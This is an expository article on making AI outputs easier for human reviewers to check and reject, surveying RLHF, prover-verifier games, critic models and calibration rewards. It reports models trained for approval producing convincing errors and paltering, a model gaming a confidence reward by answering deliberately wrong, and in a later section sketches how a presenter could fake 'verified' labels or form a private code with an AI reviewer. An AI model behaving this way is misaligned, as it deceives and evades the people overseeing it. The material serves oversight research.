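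In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less, which removed one of the few signs that had helped readers catch errors in other experiments. The trained models also wrote more tangled programs. One of their wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the task's full test set. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

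When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the larger rise came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general. The models were small by today's standards, and the programming reward only imitated human approval, but the judgments in the table came from real people.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see product details the customer could not. After training for customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed that a product had a requested feature in 84.5% of cases where it had no information about the feature, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where its information showed that the product lacked the feature, up from 11.8%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice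 answers. By that measure, it had not become much more confused about the products, but its claims depended less on what it believed.

Training also nearly doubled the harm that paltering did to customers' choices. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. A reviewer who checks each statement will find nothing wrong, as with the reply about a stomach bug that left out ketoacidosis.

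Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a small bias in ratings can grow. Their main subject is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but part of the analysis applies to any behaviour. In the simplest case, where answers showing the behaviour all score Δ points more than the rest, ideal training changes its frequency as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × Δ)

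Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are convincing errors and that each scores one point more than the other answers. Training with strength β = 2 raises the share of convincing errors to 45%. The researchers propose subtracting from the reward a penalty just large enough to stop this increase. A developer can penalise agreement with a known false belief in this way, but penalising convincing errors requires knowing which answers are wrong.

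### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game gives the training process that knowledge and adds a model that tries to cheat. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used one to train a large model, the "prover", to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that others could check. A much smaller model, the "verifier", scored its solutions. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

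The game is meant to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover solves problems correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to fool it. A missed error is a failure of soundness. A wrongful rejection, in which the verifier rejects a correct solution, is one way completeness can fail.

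Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the right ones higher. They know the correct answer to every problem.
2. They prompt the prover to take one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it should write a correct solution, and in the "sneaky" role a wrong solution with a subtle flaw.
3. They train the prover on the verifier's scores until the sneaky solutions look as convincing as the helpful ones.
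4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models and start the next round.

Let *s* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the same problem and role. The prover's reward is then

- −1 if *s* is zero or less
- *s* if *s* is positive and the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −*s* if *s* is positive and the solution does not fit the role

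A helpful prover is therefore rewarded most when its solution is right and convincing, and penalized most when its solution is wrong and very convincing. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late solution, the only error was turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge the solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so someone who accepted everything would have been correct only 50% of the time. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge with each round. By the end,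 people judged them about as well as those of the original model, which made more mistakes.

This is encouraging because writing for a small verifier also helped people, even though the prover received no human ratings during the game. The sneaky role seems to have helped too. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded only the verifier's score, people's accuracy did not significantly change, although that test had design flaws. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

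The evidence covers only grade-school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer and the reasoning fits in a few lines. Solutions to harder problems may look clear but leave out something important. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can seem coherent at each step and still skip parts that only a stronger model could fill in.

### A translator to avoid losing accuracy

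Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax". A hospital would rightly hesitate to accept twice as many wrong answers in return for answers that are easier to check.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They first trained a solver only to be correct, then froze its weights. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the answer the same. A sneaky translator, which had access to the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

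| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

The translator also preserves the solver's mistakes. About 43% of these answers were wrong, and the translator turned nearly all of them into neat explanations. The training reward only partly guards against this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average loses points in proportion to the excess, but one that convinces it less than average loses even more. The translator therefore scores highest when it is only slightly more convincing than average. This discourages it from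 writing the most persuasive case for a wrong answer but doesn't encourage it to make the mistake obvious.

Kim and Lee leave testing the translations on people to future work. The method has solved the accuracy problem, but no one has yet shown that reviewers can reject the answers that are still wrong.

### Models that write critiques

A developer can also leave the output unchanged and train another model to point out its faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained one such model, CriticGPT. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained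 CriticGPT on those ratings.

The inserted bugs gave the raters a known error to look for. A rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program may prefer the critique that sounds best, which brings back the problem with approval. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced programmers reviewing the same code, even though the programmers spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did, and its longer critiques contained both more real problems and more false ones. People who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments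 but less often added their own, much as the developers in Tufano's study added little to GPT-4's reviews.

In another test, people read CriticGPT's critiques of answers that a first rater had called flawless, and they found a serious problem in 24% of those answers. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

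A critic also needs training in when to reject. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise its own mathematics. After learning only from examples, the model accepted 98.8% of right answers but rejected 11.4% of wrong ones. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%. The paper's combined scores imply that it also rejected more correct steps, roughly 18% instead of 13%. Its ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones (d′) still improved, from about 0.7 to 1.1.

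Newer papers describe easier ways to obtain known errors and reliable critiques. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses simple rules to insert four kinds of mistake into answers about tables, then trains a small model to find them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger one, and the researchers keep a critique only if it is relevant and leads the stronger model to a correct answer. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics that watch large coding agents for 12 kinds of error and suggest how to recover. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) reports better results on seven benchmarks after turning people's critiques into criteria that a model can apply to new cases.

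These critics mainly help other models, so they do not show whether critiques help people reject more errors. Like an agent's explanation of its code, a critique supports a rejection only if the reviewer can confirm it, for example by running the program on an input that makes it fail.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess, since a wrong guess costs no more than admitting doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes having the model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and rewarding it by

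- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if the answer is wrong

The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward reaches its maximum, *p*², when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

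This reward is also higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both systems in the earlier example of 100 drafts are calibrated, but System A, which gives every draft the same label, would average a reward of 0.80² = 0.64 per draft, while System B, which uses two labels, would average 0.67.

A small change in the formula can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 for an honest attempt, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

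Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn this trick. The table shows one small model's accuracy on questions whose source passages were sometimes missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
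| Correctness minus double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The ordinary penalty barely reduced accuracy. Tan and colleagues also give general conditions under which a reward does not encourage wrong answers. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer.

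None of these rewards depends on what a reader does with the stated confidence. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, added a reader to the training. One model answered trivia questions. A second model, the listener, saw each response with the answer itself removed and decided whether to accept it based on how confident it sounded. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers equally, followed by rejected right answers, with accepted wrong answers ranked last.

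In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a model trained this way, and their acceptance of right answers did not change significantly. The model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong and used more detail and a more authoritative tone when it was right. Reviewers can therefore reject its answers with little effort, but not very credibly, because they can cite only the tone. Wrong answers that still sound confident may also be harder to reject.

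### An objective for outputs that people can reject

The objective below is a construction that combines these ideas, and nobody has tested it. It assumes, as in the translator method, that one model has already chosen the answer. A second model, the presenter, decides only how to show the answer to a reviewer. The developer scores the presenter by

*J* = *p* × *L* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *W* × *F* − *T*

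where

- *p* is the share of answers that are wrong
- *L* is the harm that rejecting a wrong answer prevents, in minutes
- *H* is the share of wrong answers that reviewers reject for a valid reason
- *W* is the harm of rejecting a right answer, in minutes
- *F* is the share of right answers that reviewers reject
- *T* is the average time a reviewer spends on an answer, in minutes, including the work of overriding it

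The objective favours credible rejections by requiring a valid reason, and quick ones by penalising review time. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, that catching a wrong answer saves 120 minutes, and that rejecting a correct one wastes ten minutes. The invented figures below show how three presentations might compare if reviewers give a valid reason each time they reject a wrong answer.

| Presentation | *H* | *F* | *T* | Approval rate | *J* |
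|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished prose | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 91.5% | 2.4 |
| Claims beside matching records | 70% | 8% | 2.5 | 85.8% | 5.2 |
| Warning on every claim | 85% | 60% | 3.0 | 37.5% | 1.8 |

Training a model on reviewers' approval would favour polished prose. Rewarding it only for the errors reviewers catch would favour warnings, which also lead reviewers to reject most of the sound answers. The training objective instead favours claims shown next to the records that match them.

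The answer has to be fixed in advance because a wrong answer that the reviewer rejects earns 120 points, minus the time spent, while a right answer that she accepts earns none. A model that also chose the answers could score best by making obvious errors. If one model has to do both jobs, the developer must add a reward for correctness large enough that an honest attempt always scores higher than a deliberate failure.

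People could not supply all the judgments needed for training, because 100,000 judgments at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. A developer would probably train the presenter with AI reviewers and test it regularly with people. The AI reviewers would have to make the mistakes that people make, such as overlooking a line when they are tired. Zhang and colleagues point out that most research on verifying AI outputs either uses the checks only for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

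### How a model could game the objective

The simplest way to game *J* is to make every answer look as if someone has already checked it. Suppose the presenter adds a green "verified" label, and reviewers then approve everything in ten seconds. They catch no errors, but they also reject no correct answers and spend very little time, so *J* is about −0.2. That is a poor score when 10% of answers are wrong. But when only 1% are wrong, the label scores best, because the polished prose scores −2.0 and the claims beside matching records score −2.5.

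If catching an error saves only 120 minutes, these reviews take more time than they save, as the objective implies. But a developer might count only the lost time and leave out the harm to a patient, so the first defence is to set *L* realistically. The second is to add deliberately wrong answers during training, so that a presenter that hides errors is penalised often enough to change its behaviour. A developer can also forbid the presenter to write labels such as "verified" and let only the software that ran the check add them.

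A model may learn to recognise deliberately wrong answers by how the developer made them. In the first round of the game by Kirchner and colleagues, a very small model could tell almost perfectly from a solution's style whether it came from the helpful or the sneaky role. A presenter could likewise learn to expose planted errors and leave natural ones hidden. As in an audit, the training set should therefore include real mistakes. It should especially include omissions, because otherwise the presenter could save time and avoid rejections by making fewer claims.

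A presenter and an AI reviewer that train together could also develop a private code. The presenter might start every doubtful answer with "Overall", and the reviewer might learn to reject those answers. Both would score well, but a physician reading the answers would not notice the signal. Testing with fresh reviewers who have never seen the presenter's work would reveal the code. This is not a complete defence. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading-task evaluators had not supplied the training ratings and still accepted more errors. Some of the fresh reviewers should therefore have more time, better tools or more expertise than those used in training.

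The most important safeguard is ground truth that the model cannot influence. If experts judge an answer by reading the presenter's explanation, the presenter can score well by persuading them. They should settle the correct answer before they see the explanation, or use a later result such as a laboratory test. Someone also has to compare each reason for a rejection with the known error. Otherwise, the presenter could earn credit when reviewers reject a wrong answer on a vague suspicion.

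The method is limited by its need for answers that experts can establish independently. Mathematics, code with thorough tests and some diagnoses have such answers, but a letter of advice or a business plan often doesn't. A model trained to present mathematical answers may not behave the same way on such work.

### Training, prompting or changing the screen

A developer might get some of the same benefits by asking a model to state its doubts or criticise an output. Prompting takes few resources and is easy to undo. In the CriticGPT study, an ordinary version of ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Special training improved on that result, and McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching the gain through initial training alone would take about 30 times as much computing power.

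Prompts can also backfire. When Liang and colleagues told several models to reason step by step before answering, the answers contained more paltering and empty phrases. In the trivia experiment, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues prompted the untrained model to state its confidence, but it still often sounded certain about wrong answers.

Changing the screen has the advantage that ordinary software can do it. If the software retrieves a line from a patient's record and places it beside a claim, the model cannot misquote it. The model still chooses which claims to make, so the software should also list findings in the record that the answer does not mention. A clinic can test such a change on its own reviewers within months, without access to the model.

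None of these studies used human reviewers to compare training, prompting and a new screen on the same errors. Until one does, an organisation that uses AI has good reason to start with the screen and the prompt, because it can test and reverse changes to them. Training makes more sense for developers, who can collect ground truth from many customers and spread the cost. Developers would also have to repeat the human tests for each new model, because a presentation that exposed one model's mistakes may hide those of the next model.
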